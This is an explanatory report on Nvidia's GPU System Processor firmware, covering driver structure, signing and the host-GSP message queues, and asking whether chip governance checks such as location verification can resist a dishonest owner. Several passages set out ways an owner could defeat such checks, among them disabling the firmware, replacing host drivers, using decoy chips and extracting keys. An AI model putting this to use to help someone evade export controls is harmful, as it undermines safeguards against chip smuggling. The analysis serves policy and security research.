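# Nvidia's GPU System Processor: which driver code runs on the GPU, and whether the owner can tamper with it

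## The GPU, its driver and an owner who controls the computer

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. The first GPUs drew images for games. Companies now use GPUs by the tens of thousands to train and run AI models, and Nvidia designs most of the chips used for this. A GPU sits on a board inside a larger computer, and the rest of that computer (its main processor, its memory and the software running there) is the *host*. The host sends work to the GPU and collects the results through software called the driver.

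For most of Nvidia's history, nearly the whole driver ran on the host computer's CPU. Since 2021, the company has moved much of it into a program that runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor inside the GPU. Nvidia signs that program and keeps its source code private. Nvidia cites performance as a reason for the change, but it also matters for AI policy, because some researchers and legislators want AI chips to carry checks that an owner might prefer to remove, such as a test of which country the chip is in. Such a check could go in either the part of the driver on the CPU or the part on the GSP.

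### Three layers of software

A program that needs to multiply two large matrices on the GPU first calls a *user-mode library*, which runs with the same limited privileges as the program. AI software mostly uses Nvidia's CUDA library, libcuda.so, which turns the request into GPU machine code using a compiler that ships with it. The library reaches the hardware through the *kernel modules*, which run inside the core of the operating system with full access to the machine. According to Nvidia's list of driver components, nvidia.ko gives all the other components above it low-level access to the GPU, and nvidia-uvm.ko lets CUDA programs share memory between the main processor and the GPU. The libraries and kernel modules together are called the *host driver*.

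The layer below them is *firmware*, a program that runs on a processor inside the device. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of the driver's manual, the GSP can take over initializing and managing the GPU, which driver code on the main processor traditionally did. The kernel modules send the GSP requests, and it returns results. It has no network connection of its own. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security study of Nvidia's H100 GPU, describes the GSP as communicating only with the kernel-mode driver, so a message from a distant server reaches the firmware only if software on the host passes it along.

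The firmware also starts out on the host, as ordinary files on disk that come with the driver. One of them, gsp_tu10x.bin, is named after the Turing generation of GPUs. The kernel module sends the right file to the GPU at start-up, so whoever controls the computer has a copy of the firmware and runs the software that delivers it.

| Layer | Where it runs | Source code | Can the owner run an altered copy? |
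|---|---|---|---|
| User-mode libraries, such as CUDA | Host, with the application's privileges | Mostly closed | Yes |
| Kernel modules | Host, inside the operating system | Public since 2022 in the open version | Yes |
| GSP firmware | GSP, inside the GPU | Closed | No, as long as the GPU's signature check holds |

Whether the source is public (third column) only partly determines whether the owner can tamper with the code (fourth column). Public source makes a kernel module easier to change, and Nvidia explains how to download, build and install it. But the owner can also interfere with closed code on the host. To watch the driver at work, Gu and colleagues added instrumentation to the open kernel modules and, for the closed CUDA software, loaded modified libraries ahead of the originals. Neither method worked for the firmware, so they had to infer what it does from the traffic going in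 and out and from Nvidia's patents.

### What a signature protects

To sign a file, Nvidia computes a *hash* of it, a short number that changes if even one bit of the file changes. It then combines the hash with a secret number, its private key, to produce the signature. Anyone can have the matching public key, which can confirm that the signature fits both the file and the private key but cannot be used to make a new signature. The GPU performs this test before it runs any firmware, in a start-up sequence that begins with code fixed in the chip. Nertney (2023) adds in an Nvidia white paper, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, that the hardware then blocks changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset. If an owner edits the file to delete a check, the GPU will not run it.

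Signing the firmware protects it from change, but anyone who has the file can still read it and study how it works unless it is also encrypted. According to Nertney, Nvidia introduced firmware authentication with the V100 GPU and encryption with the later T4, to stop attackers from searching the code for weaknesses.

A signature on the firmware does not force the owner to run it. According to NVIDIA's manual, setting NVreg_EnableGpuFirmware=0 on the host makes the driver run without the GSP firmware. This option is limited to the older, proprietary kernel modules, which do not support Blackwell or later GPUs. Even when a GPU cannot start without its firmware, host software controls which firmware functions it calls and supplies their data, so genuine firmware will give a wrong answer if that data is wrong.

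### A test of which country a chip is in

A *governance check* is a test in a chip or its software that enforces or verifies a rule, such as a test of the chip's location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses several candidates, including reports of how much computation a chip has done and licences that expire after a set amount of work.

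The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the GPUs legally, then someone relabels them and ships them to China.

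Suppose a GPU should be in Malaysia. A *landmark server*, a machine at a known place in Kuala Lumpur, sends it a random number over the internet. The GPU signs the number with a private key that no other chip has, and the signature goes back to the server. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away that chip can be. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip is within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A 4-millisecond reply means the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, and no part of China is that close to Kuala Lumpur. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

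Either network congestion or distance can cause a slow reply, and the delay alone doesn't show which one did. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden location unless the measurements rule that out. They also describe a stricter design in which the chip determines its own location and restricts its own operation, without an outside authority making the decision.

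Nvidia will require specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). In any such scheme, some code must receive the server's message, obtain the GPU's signature and send that signature back to the server. An engineer could put that code in a user-mode program, in a kernel module or, if Nvidia agreed to sign it, in the GSP firmware.

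### The owner as adversary

*Owner* here means whoever controls the computer that holds the GPU, whatever the sales contract says. Most computer security protects that person from others, but O'Gara and colleagues write that with governance checks, "the users themselves could be attackers". Many owners will be honest, but a check that works only on honest owners is little more useful than asking them where their chips are.

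A dishonest owner has full privileges on the host, and so can replace the operating system, rebuild a kernel module with the check left out, or swap a library for one that returns whatever answer the owner likes. The owner also controls the local network, and can drop, delay or copy the landmark server's messages or forward them to a different machine. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner could also speed up replies by renting private fibre, which avoids the detours and congestion of the public internet. The formula above allows for this because it assumes the signal travels at the speed of light. A regulator who assumed a slower, more realistic speed to get a tighter estimate could be fooled by this.

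The owner also has physical access to the board, and can probe the connection between the GPU and the host or move the GPU to another building. An owner with enough money and skill can open the chip. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes might be able to extract the keys that current location checks depend on. An owner who had the key could, for example, leave a decoy in Malaysia to answer the server's checks while using the real GPU in China.

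Two things the owner does not start with are Nvidia's private signing key and the private key inside the GPU.

Some owners will try much harder than others to tamper with the GPU. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale from Aarne and colleagues (2024) that runs from attackers who spend little and very much fear discovery, through those who spend heavily but still want to avoid being caught, to those who spend heavily and do not care who finds out. Rebuilding a kernel module is inexpensive and leaves no mark on the hardware, so a check that can be defeated this way is weak against almost everyone on the scale. Probably only the better-funded attackers would try to extract a key with an ion beam.

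### How confidential computing differs

Confidential computing was designed to defend against a different attacker than an owner who controls the computer. Location checks already rely on it, though, because Nvidia's version supplies the key that the GPU uses to prove its identity.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes that opponent as an untrustworthy compute provider. A customer who rents a computer worries that the provider will read the data on it, or will run a different program and return false results. The remedy is a *confidential virtual machine*, a complete computer in software that the customer controls and whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host cannot read it. Nvidia extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation. The provider would have to collude with the hardware manufacturer to break the protection.

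The design places very little trust in the host. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker may control the host's operating system and its hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), tamper with traffic on the way to the GPU, install different firmware on the GPU or remove the GPU from its slot. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, add that a misbehaving host might misreport the time to the virtual machine.

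The software inside the virtual machine, by contrast, has to be trusted. Nvidia's host driver runs there, including its kernel modules, and Gu and colleagues note that the virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU. Anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) says that the underlying Intel and AMD technology also requires trust in the guest operating system and its privileged users. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a malicious guest image, meaning a virtual machine built to misbehave, among the dangers that the system does not protect against. This is reasonable for a cloud customer, who chose the virtual machine and has no motive to sabotage it.

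An owner under export controls may have a strong motive to tamper. A company that has its own servers can run the hypervisor and also build the virtual machine, with a modified driver inside. The encryption between the two still works, but the company controls both sides. Confidential computing protects a trusted virtual machine from a hostile host, whereas a governance check has to hold when the adversary controls the host, the virtual machine and the driver. NVIDIA describes a type of deployment, for AI labs on dedicated machines, in which the tenant's host software and administrators remain trusted, even though a regulator would want to check those administrators.

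The two cases also differ in the risk of physical attack. Under Nertney's white paper, the H100 should withstand a probe on the connection to the GPU, but sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, lists the host's commitment not to mount invasive physical attacks among the things a user must trust. A cloud company with a reputation to protect can credibly make that commitment, but a smuggler will not make it. Denial of service is also out of scope, because a host can always cut the power or the network. For a cloud customer this means an outage, but an owner who wants to avoid a check can simply not respond, unless the rules treat no response as a failure.

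Some of the technology still applies when the owner controls the computer. A GPU can sign a statement of the firmware it is running, using a key that software in the virtual machine cannot read. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a developer might use such evidence to demonstrate facts about its computing to a regulator, and rates Nvidia's H100 implementation the most relevant at present because the protection is on the AI chip itself. The regulator does not have to trust the owner's driver to believe the signature, but does have to trust it to believe any information the driver supplied.

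An owner using only software can change everything on the host, but cannot change signed code inside the GPU unless that code or the signature check has a flaw. The GSP firmware is therefore an obvious place to put a check. The open questions are whether moving a check there from the host driver stops the owner from removing it, and whether an owner who still controls the firmware's inputs can defeat the check by falsifying them.

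## Finding out whether a driver runs partly on the GPU

A check in the GSP firmware has no effect if the GPU's driver doesn't use that firmware. Whether the driver uses it depends on the GPU's generation, the driver release and which of two versions of the kernel modules the owner installed. Nvidia has changed the defaults several times since 2021. On Linux, an administrator can find out in about a minute whether the firmware is running.

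### Checking a running machine

The driver includes a command-line tool, nvidia-smi, and the command `nvidia-smi -q` prints a status report for each GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, from the manual for driver 575.64, the "GSP Firmware Version" line in this report shows a version number if the firmware is in use and "N/A" if it is not. A text file for each GPU under `/proc/driver/nvidia/gpus` contains the same information. The number should match the driver's version, because NVIDIA requires the open kernel modules to run with firmware and user-mode libraries from the same release.

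The firmware files are weaker evidence, because early drivers put them on disk even though most GPUs did not yet use them. They sit in a folder named after the driver release, such as /lib/firmware/nvidia/575.64/. One file may also serve several generations of GPU, so a machine with a Hopper card may have no file named after Hopper.

The loaded kernel modules can also show whether a GPU is using GSP firmware. Nvidia ships them in two flavours, *open* (with public source code) and *proprietary*, which cannot run at the same time. The open modules cannot work without GSP firmware, so a GPU running on them is using it. A GPU running on the proprietary modules may or may not be, and only the nvidia-smi line shows which. The command `modinfo nvidia | grep license` prints "Dual MIT/GPL" for the open flavour and "NVIDIA" for the proprietary one, and the file /proc/driver/nvidia/version includes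 "Open Kernel Module" if the open flavour is loaded.

All of these answers come from software on the host. They are good enough for an administrator checking their own machine, but an owner who wanted to mislead an inspector could alter nvidia-smi to print any version number.

### How the defaults changed from 2021 to 2026

The firmware first drew outside attention in the summer of 2021, when threedots.ovh's short blog post *NVIDIA GSP Firmware* described a new 34-megabyte file, gsp.bin, in recent Linux drivers. The file was a program for a RISC-V processor (RISC-V is an open standard for processor instructions). It held code for Turing, two branches of the Ampere generation and a generation Nvidia had not yet released. The blogger pointed out that an open-source driver project might benefit, since the code left on the main processor could then be fully open.

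According to Nvidia's own manual, GSP use began before January 2022, the date given in press reports. NVIDIA's *Chapter 41. GSP Firmware*, written for driver 470.94, already states that "a few select products" use the GSP by default. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Unlocks GPU System Processor (GSP) for Improved System Performance* (2022) quoted the same words from the 510 manual and described driver 510.39.01 as opening the processor to wider use on selected GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Driver Unlocks Performance Boosting GPU System Processor* said these ranged from the Tesla T4 up to the A100, A2 and A40, all of them data-centre cards.

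| Driver series | Date | GPUs that use GSP firmware by default | Kernel modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 | 2021 | "A few select products" | Proprietary only |
| 510 | January 2022 | Selected data-centre cards, including the T4 and A100 | Proprietary only |
| 515 | May 2022 | Selected data-centre cards | First open modules; proprietary by default |
| 550 | By mid-2024 | Selected data-centre cards, now including the L4, L40 and H100 | Proprietary by default |
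| 560 | Announced July 2024 | Any GPU on the open modules | Open by default |
| 575 | June 2025 | All Turing and later GPUs | Open by default |
| 595 | March 2026 | All Turing and later GPUs | Open by default, and the only choice for Blackwell and later |
| 620 | November 2026 | No reported change | No reported change |

Nvidia moved its data-centre cards, which include the chips that matter most to export controls, to the GSP years before its gaming cards. NVIDIA's *Chapter 43. GSP Firmware*, for driver 515.57, lists the cards that used the firmware by default, among them the T4, A10, A30, A40 and several versions of the A100. Owners of other Turing or later GPUs could turn it on with a setting, but display and power-management features did not yet work correctly. The list in NVIDIA's manual for driver 550.78 is longer but still contains no GeForce gaming card. By driver 575, the list was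 gone and the default covered every GPU from Turing on. NVIDIA's *Version 575.57.08(Linux)/576.57(Windows)* (2025) dates that driver's first data-centre release to 3 June 2025.

NVIDIA changed the default kernel modules on a separate timetable, announcing in July 2024 that the open flavour would become the default with driver 560. The change also affected people who never choose a driver. Installing CUDA 12.5 through its main Linux package brought in the proprietary driver 555, while the same step with CUDA 12.6 brought in the open driver 560. NVIDIA's *Unix graphics feature deprecation schedule* says that the stand-alone installer uses the open modules only if they can drive every GPU in the machine, so one old card can put a newer card on the proprietary modules. For GPU virtualization, in which several virtual machines share a card, NVIDIA recommended the open flavour only from the Ada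 generation on. An A100 in a virtualized server could easily have stayed on the proprietary flavour after 2024.

At the end of November 2026, Nvidia listed 620.73.04 as its current production driver for Linux. Linuxiac's *NVIDIA 620.70.06 Kicks Off New R620 Linux Driver Series* (2026) describes graphics and game fixes in the first 620 release and mentions no change to the GSP. The 580 series was the last to support GPUs without a GSP, so every card the current drivers support has one.

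### Why the open modules need a GSP

Nvidia introduced Turing, the first generation with a GSP, in 2018. Nvidia says the open modules cannot support older cards because the modules depend on this processor. They leave much of the work of starting and managing the GPU to the GSP's firmware. A V100, from the earlier Volta generation, has no GSP to receive their requests.

Nvidia builds the open and proprietary modules from the same underlying source code, but the proprietary modules can also do the GSP's share of the work on the main processor. They ran older cards this way, and can still run some newer ones this way with the GSP firmware switched off.

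In *nouveau*, a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, Red Hat engineer Airlie connects this design to Nvidia's decision to publish its kernel code. Nvidia had moved its "secrets" to the GSP, so it could release the remaining kernel code under the permissive MIT licence. A version that also ran on older cards would have had to include the code Nvidia wanted to keep private.

### What Nvidia published in 2022

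In May 2022, with driver 515, Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel modules under both the MIT licence and the GPL, which allow anyone to change and redistribute them. Nvidia called the code production-ready for Turing and Ampere data-centre GPUs but only "alpha-quality" for gaming and workstation cards. The GSP firmware and the user-mode libraries, including CUDA, stayed closed. The open and proprietary kernel modules use the same GSP firmware. Nvidia still develops the modules in-house. It posts a snapshot of the source with each release and reviews patches from outsiders before merging any into its private code.

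Nvidia's reasons for the release were mostly practical. Developers could trace a problem through the driver's code, companies could build the driver into their own customized Linux kernels, and distributions such as Ubuntu and SUSE could package and sign it. Nvidia also expected outside review to improve the driver's quality and security. Hackaday's *NVIDIA Releases Drivers With Openness Flavor* (2022) adds that the open modules could use some internal Linux kernel functions that are reserved for GPL modules, which the old driver could not use.

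Critics thought the release revealed much less than it seemed to. Hector Martin, a developer of Asahi Linux, wrote on 12 May 2022 that Nvidia had "moved most of it to firmware" and made the open driver call into that firmware, in which he counted almost 900 functions. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's moved most of the code to firmware* reports that he also thought patents and licensing agreements might have left Nvidia little choice. Hackaday similarly complained that much of the old proprietary code now ran on a different processor and was as opaque as before. Its writer still welcomed the release, calling it "a mixed bag".

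Nvidia credited the gradual introduction of the GSP over the previous year with making the release possible, which is close to what Martin said happened. The firmware was also already 34 megabytes in mid-2021, so Nvidia had moved much of the code long before it published anything. The two sides disagree about how much the remaining code is worth. Martin's figures aren't enough to settle that, because the 34 megabytes include separate code for several generations of GPU, and a count of firmware functions is little help in estimating the share of the driver that moved without a count of what stayed behind.

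Nouveau, an independent open-source Linux driver for Nvidia cards, became more useful by relying on more closed code. Nvidia GPUs have required signed firmware since the second Maxwell generation in 2014. According to Airlie's slides, this held Nouveau back because it could not raise the GPU's clock speed without suitable firmware. In 2022 Nvidia suggested that Nouveau use the GSP firmware to manage clocks and temperature. Nouveau's developers later did so, as Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports, and made the firmware mandatory for RTX 40 cards and later.

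The release lets outsiders read every request the kernel modules send to the firmware, but not the source of the code that handles it. Any expert could therefore audit a governance check in the open modules, but outsiders could audit one in the firmware only with access to Nvidia's private source or by reverse-engineering the compiled program.

### Switching the firmware off

Setting NVreg_EnableGpuFirmware=0 turns the firmware off, but it works only with the proprietary modules, so an owner can use it only on a GPU that those modules support. The setting is still available after the change of defaults. NVIDIA's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware*, from the FreeBSD manual for driver 595.80, describes an equivalent.

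| GPU | Has a GSP? | Can an Nvidia driver run it without GSP firmware? |
|---|---|---|
| Volta and older, such as the V100 | No | Yes, always |
| Turing, Ampere, Ada and Hopper, such as the A100 and H100 | Yes | Yes, with the proprietary modules |
| Grace Hopper; Blackwell and later | Yes | No |

Users' reports fit this pattern. In February 2026, markusgalileo (2026) described trying the setting on a machine with the open modules in *how to set/check nvidia module parameters*. nvidia-smi still showed firmware version 590.48.01, and another user explained that the open driver needs the firmware to start the GPU. A user in the Nvidia forum thread *5070 vs. GSP firmware* had fixed low frame rates on an RTX 3060 by turning the firmware off, but couldn't do the same on a new RTX 5070, a Blackwell card. The owner of an RTX 3070 laptop reported in *Driver 580 GSP firmware crash (Xid 120/154) on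 RTX 3070 Mobile* that driver 580 froze when they connected an external monitor. Going back to the 535 series with the GSP off fixed the problem, and the laptop was still running that way in March 2026.

Both successes were on Ampere consumer cards. Nvidia's manuals list no exception for the H100, but anyone whose plan depends on this should test the setting on an actual H100.

These users were not evading anything. Nvidia acknowledges that the open modules start the GPU more slowly than the proprietary modules do with the firmware off, and can also take longer to enter and leave power-saving modes. A regulator who found the GSP switched off on an A100 could not infer bad intent from that alone.

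A dishonest owner could use the same setting to avoid a check in the firmware. On an A100, the owner would install the proprietary modules, change the setting and restart. How much this matters depends on the kind of check. If the firmware is supposed to stop the chip after a set amount of work, the chip could keep computing with the firmware switched off. Switching it off would also stop any replies the firmware is supposed to send to a landmark server, but a regulator who treats a missing reply as a failed check would notice.

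Nvidia could drop the setting from future drivers, though its schedule gives no date for ending the proprietary flavour. Dropping it would not affect copies that owners already have. The laptop owner solved the problem by going back to an older driver series, and an A100 owner could keep an old driver for the same purpose unless something in the GPU prevented it from working. Requiring confidential computing mode would be more promising. Nvidia supports that mode only with the open modules, and a GPU running in it on Nvidia's own drivers must be using its GSP.

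An owner who wanted to avoid the firmware on Blackwell would need a driver that Nvidia does not offer. Independent developers can write drivers. *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features* (Ferreira, 2026) describes one from December 2026 that enables functions Nvidia had left locked on the V100, but the V100 has no GSP. Nouveau depends on the firmware from the RTX 40 series on, but this does not prove that the hardware requires it, since Nvidia's proprietary modules support Ada, the RTX 40 generation, with the firmware off. Nvidia has released no such alternative for Blackwell that could be copied or studied, so an owner would probably have to work out how to start and manage the GPU from scratch.

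## Tracing which tasks the host and the GPU each perform

The core of Nvidia's driver is the Resource Manager, which tracks the GPU's shared resources, such as memory and processing engines, and handles requests to use them. According to an Nvidia note that Phoronix reprints, the Resource Manager is now split into a host portion, CPU-RM, and a GPU portion, GSP-RM. CPU-RM makes up most of nvidia.ko, and GSP-RM is the main part of the signed firmware.

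The Resource Manager creates an object for each resource a program uses, such as a block of memory or a *channel*, which is a queue that carries work to the GPU. The program gets a client number from the kernel module and then requests objects under that number. Open-IOV, a documentation project on GPU virtualization, compares creating an object to calling a constructor in a language such as C#. Once an object exists, the program can send it *control calls* to read or change state.

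Nvidia's software development kit defines at least 1,588 control commands. Gu and colleagues extracted their codes to interpret the traffic they had captured between a host and an H100. CPU-RM handles some of these commands alone and forwards others to the GPU. The published source marks the forwarded commands with the flag RMCTRL_FLAGS_ROUTE_TO_PHYSICAL ("physical" is Nvidia's word for the GPU's side of the Resource Manager). The flag is a starting point for finding out where a function runs. A command without it starts on the host, but the code that handles it may still send its own request to the firmware.

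### Which side does what

| Task | Host driver | GSP firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | Delivers the firmware, supplies settings, waits | Sets up most of the hardware |
| Clocks and power | Requests suspend, hibernation or shutdown | Sets clock speeds and manages power |
| Memory allocation | Tracks free GPU memory and assigns it | Keeps records of the memory it needs to use |
| Address mapping | Writes most of the tables that map addresses to memory | Small role |
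| Error handling | Repairs or reports faults | Detects many errors and notifies the host |
| Virtualization | Requests virtual GPUs and gives them to virtual machines | Creates them |
| Starting compute work | The CUDA library writes commands to a channel | Sets up the channel, but does not handle each launch |

For the tasks in the first two rows, NVIDIA says using the GSP improves performance because it can access the GPU's internals with less delay than the main processor can. The host still makes some decisions. When a laptop goes to sleep, for example, the operating system decides to suspend and the driver passes the request to the firmware.

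The host still does most of the memory management. Gu and colleagues traced how the driver frees GPU memory and found that the kernel module's memory manager starts by writing commands to erase the old contents. The nvidia-uvm.ko module maintains the address tables for memory that the CPU and GPU share, and the GPU's hardware uses those tables at each access.

The message functions listed in Nova, a new Linux driver for Nvidia GPUs, include ones to allocate memory, map memory and free objects, according to a copy of the code hosted by Google. Their names begin with NV_VGPU_MSG because Nvidia's virtual-GPU software uses the same message format. The list therefore does not prove that a driver on an ordinary machine ever calls these functions, or that the firmware does this work there.

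The host and the GPU both handle errors. If a program accesses memory that is not currently mapped, the GPU records a fault. Some faults are *replayable*, meaning the host can fix the mapping and the GPU can retry the access. In confidential computing mode, the GSP collects both replayable and non-replayable faults, copies them into the host's memory and notifies the driver. Outside that mode, the two kinds reach the driver by different routes.

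According to Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver*, the host driver can instruct the firmware to create virtual functions. Each one looks like a separate device to the host, which can assign it to a virtual machine as a virtual GPU.

### The queues between the host and the firmware

CPU-RM and GSP-RM exchange messages through a block of host memory that the GPU can also read and write. In October 2025 an Nvidia engineer described the block's layout on Ampere GPUs in a proposed addition to the Linux kernel's documentation (Fernandes, *docs: gpu: nova-core: Document GSP RPC message queue architecture*). The block contains two circular queues. The host writes requests to the *command queue*, and the firmware writes replies and notices to the *status queue*.

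Each queue has a 4-kilobyte page for its header and 63 more pages for messages. Another page lists the addresses of all 129 pages, which total about half a megabyte. Gu and colleagues found an address table with 129 entries on an H100, so the layout seems not to have changed between Ampere and Hopper.

To send a request, the host copies it into the command queue and moves that queue's write pointer forward. The GSP compares the write pointer with its own read pointer. If the read pointer is behind, a message is waiting, so the GSP reads it and moves the read pointer forward. Replies work the same way in the other direction, through the status queue. The GSP stores its read pointer next to the status queue, in the part of the block that it already writes to. The host and the GSP therefore never write to the same place, and neither has to lock the queues.

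Most messages from the host are *remote procedure calls*, requests for another processor to run a function and return the result. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver*, each message has three parts:

- **Message header:** details for the queue itself. Fernandes lists a checksum, a sequence number and space for the authentication data that confidential computing mode uses.
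- **Call header:** the number of the function to run, the length of the message and a field for the result code.
- **Payload:** the function's parameters. For a control call, this begins with another small header.

The call header also has a field called "signature", which holds the same value, 0x43505256, in every message. It marks the message format and is not a cryptographic signature.

A message can fill at most 16 pages, or 64 kilobytes, and the driver splits anything longer into several messages. After sending a message, the Nouveau driver can continue at once, wait for the full reply, or wait for the reply and then discard it.

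Public documentation of the queues is still sparse. John Hubbard, another Nvidia engineer, replied to Fernandes that the draft did not explain what happens when a queue is full, or how the two sides detect and handle a corrupted message.

### The first exchange after start-up

Nova's source shows the first messages in a short and readable form. In Courbot (2026), in *gpu: nova-core: run unload sequence upon unbinding*, a set of patches from Nvidia engineers, they run as follows:

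1. The driver sends SetSystemInfo, which describes the GPU's connection to the host.
2. It sends SetRegistry, a table of named settings. Neither of these messages gets a reply.
3. It waits for a notice from the firmware that initialization is complete.
4. It sends GetGspStaticInfo, an empty request. The firmware's reply contains facts about the GPU that stay the same while it runs, including its name, which Nova prints in the system log.

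The firmware cannot verify whether an honest driver wrote the first two messages. In step 4, code signed by Nvidia sends information about the GPU to the host.

Nova had been leaving the GSP running after detaching from the GPU, even though the firmware could still access shared memory that the operating system was about to reuse. Courbot's fix, in the same patches, sends the GSP a shutdown command and waits up to five seconds for it to stop. The firmware is thus a separate program that can keep running after the driver detaches.

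### A temperature query from start to finish

Suppose an administrator runs nvidia-smi to check a GPU's temperature. The tool and its library are closed source, but the published kernel source shows most of the path the request takes.

1. nvidia-smi calls a function in Nvidia's management library, libnvidia-ml.so.
2. The library makes a system call to nvidia.ko. It supplies a client number, an object that represents the GPU, a command number and space for the answer.
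3. CPU-RM looks up the client and passes the command to its general routine for control calls. This is named serverControl in the copy of Nvidia's source on DragonFly BSD's code browser.
4. The temperature sensor is on the GPU's side, so CPU-RM packs the command into a remote procedure call.
5. A routine called _kgspRpcSendMessage confirms that the GPU has not shut down. It then puts the message in the command queue, and the driver alerts the GSP.
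6. GSP-RM reads the message, gets the temperature and writes a reply to the status queue.
7. CPU-RM, which has been checking the status queue for an answer, copies the reply out and moves its read pointer forward.
8. nvidia.ko returns the number to the library, and nvidia-smi prints it.

The firmware produces the number in step 6, and everything before and after that step is host code that the owner can change.

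CPU-RM keeps the records of free GPU memory, so it can probably answer at least part of a memory query without sending the firmware a new request.

A driver also cannot use a firmware function that it has no code to call. LWN reported that Nouveau's sensor monitoring did not work at all when the driver first gained GSP support, in Linux 6.7. Nvidia's driver could already read temperatures through the same firmware.

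### Whether compute work passes through the GSP

The GSP firmware helps set up a channel. After that, the CUDA library sends ordinary compute work directly to the GPU's hardware rather than through the GSP.

Creating a channel requires a request to GSP-RM, as Nouveau's code shows. Nouveau developer Skeggs stored each channel as a GSP-RM object and copied the request's definition from Nvidia's published source. After GSP-RM creates the object, the driver makes the channel's memory available to the program that asked for it.

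To launch a calculation, the CUDA library writes commands into a buffer, adds the buffer's address to the channel's list and updates a pointer to show that the list has a new entry. The hardware then fetches and runs the commands. The library does its part with the application's ordinary privileges, without calling the kernel module. A training job can launch thousands of short calculations per second, some lasting only a few microseconds, so exchanging messages with the GSP for each one would slow the job considerably.

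Gu and colleagues provide the best outside evidence. They instrumented Nvidia's kernel modules and an encryption library that CUDA uses, then ran CUDA programs on an H100. They concluded that CUDA's closed libraries manage most of the launching and data movement, "with no visibility from the kernel space". The GSP communicates only with the kernel-mode driver, so a launch that bypasses that driver cannot reach the GSP as a message.

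Gu and colleagues used a test machine in confidential computing mode, where launches may take a less direct route. They suspect that SEC2, another processor in the GPU, decrypts and verifies the details of each launch before it runs. They call this "reasoned speculation" because the CUDA libraries are closed-source. If they are right, some of Nvidia's signed code handles every launch in that mode, but it runs on SEC2 rather than the GSP.

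While a program runs, a memory fault, a hardware error, a change of clock speed or a request for another channel can involve the GSP again.

### What the firmware could observe or refuse

Nvidia could write GSP firmware that prevents the GPU from starting, rejects requests for channels or keeps the clock speed low until it receives a valid licence. All three would work even if the owner replaced the host driver, provided that the GPU needs the firmware to run, which an A100 does not.

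Refusing to create new channels would not stop a job that already has them. If the firmware checked the licence only when a program requested a channel, a company could start a six-week training run and finish it on the same channels, even if the licence expired in week two. To prevent this, the firmware would need a timer and a way to stop channels already in use. This seems feasible, since GSP-RM manages those channels.

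Measuring how much work a chip has done is harder. GSP firmware cannot count launches it never receives, and even an exact count would not show how large each calculation was. The firmware could instead estimate activity from power use, clock speed or hardware counters. Nvidia's list of message functions includes one for engine utilization, which suggests that its software can already measure how busy parts of the GPU are. But a GPU can be as busy running a weather simulation as training a language model, so a limit based on these estimates would restrict total use, not AI training specifically.

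The firmware could in principle look at the data itself. In confidential computing mode, the kernel module cannot reach the GPU's protected memory directly, so it uses the GSP to copy data in and out. Gu and colleagues recorded 453 such reads and 3,941 such writes over the life of one virtual machine. Firmware that can read this memory might search it for signs of a particular model or program. But the owner chooses how to arrange the data and could probably rearrange it enough to escape a simple search.

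A location check would require much less of the firmware. The firmware would sign the landmark server's random number, which fits the existing pattern of request and answer, and it would not need to see any compute work. If Nvidia also wanted the chip to stop working after a failed check, it could combine the check with the kind of timer described above.

### Nouveau and Nova load the same firmware

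The same signed firmware also works with host drivers that Nvidia does not ship. Phoronix reports that the GSP-RM files Nouveau uses come directly from Nvidia's driver package. Nouveau's developers could not alter these signed files, so they wrote host code that sends the messages the firmware expects. For example, *drm/nouveau/gsp/r535* (Skeggs, 2023) added the code for making control calls.

Nouveau's GSP support is awkward to maintain because Nvidia changes the message format between firmware releases. The first version was written for the 535 series, and a newer series may arrange the same information differently. A driver written outside Nvidia can use the firmware as long as it matches the version it loads.

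Nova is the planned successor to Nouveau for GPUs that have a GSP. It is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Of its two main parts, nova-core handles the hardware and firmware, and nova-drm connects to the rest of Linux's graphics system. Krummrich (2025) introduced the first code in *gpu: nova-core: add initial driver stub*, warning that it "may not be functional". That version did little more than identify the GPU and request four firmware files from release 535.113.01. By May 2026, Nova's code contained message definitions for release 570.144.

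Nvidia engineers write much of Nova, so Nouveau is the better evidence that outsiders can use the firmware. Nouveau was also further along in 2026. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Hopper & Blackwell GPU Support Moves Closer For Open-Source Nova Driver* noted that Nouveau could already run Hopper and Blackwell GPUs through the GSP, while Nova's developers were on the twelfth version of the patches to add that support. That code went into Nova in August, according to 快科技's *开源GPU驱动再进一步！英伟达Nova大幅更新* (2026).

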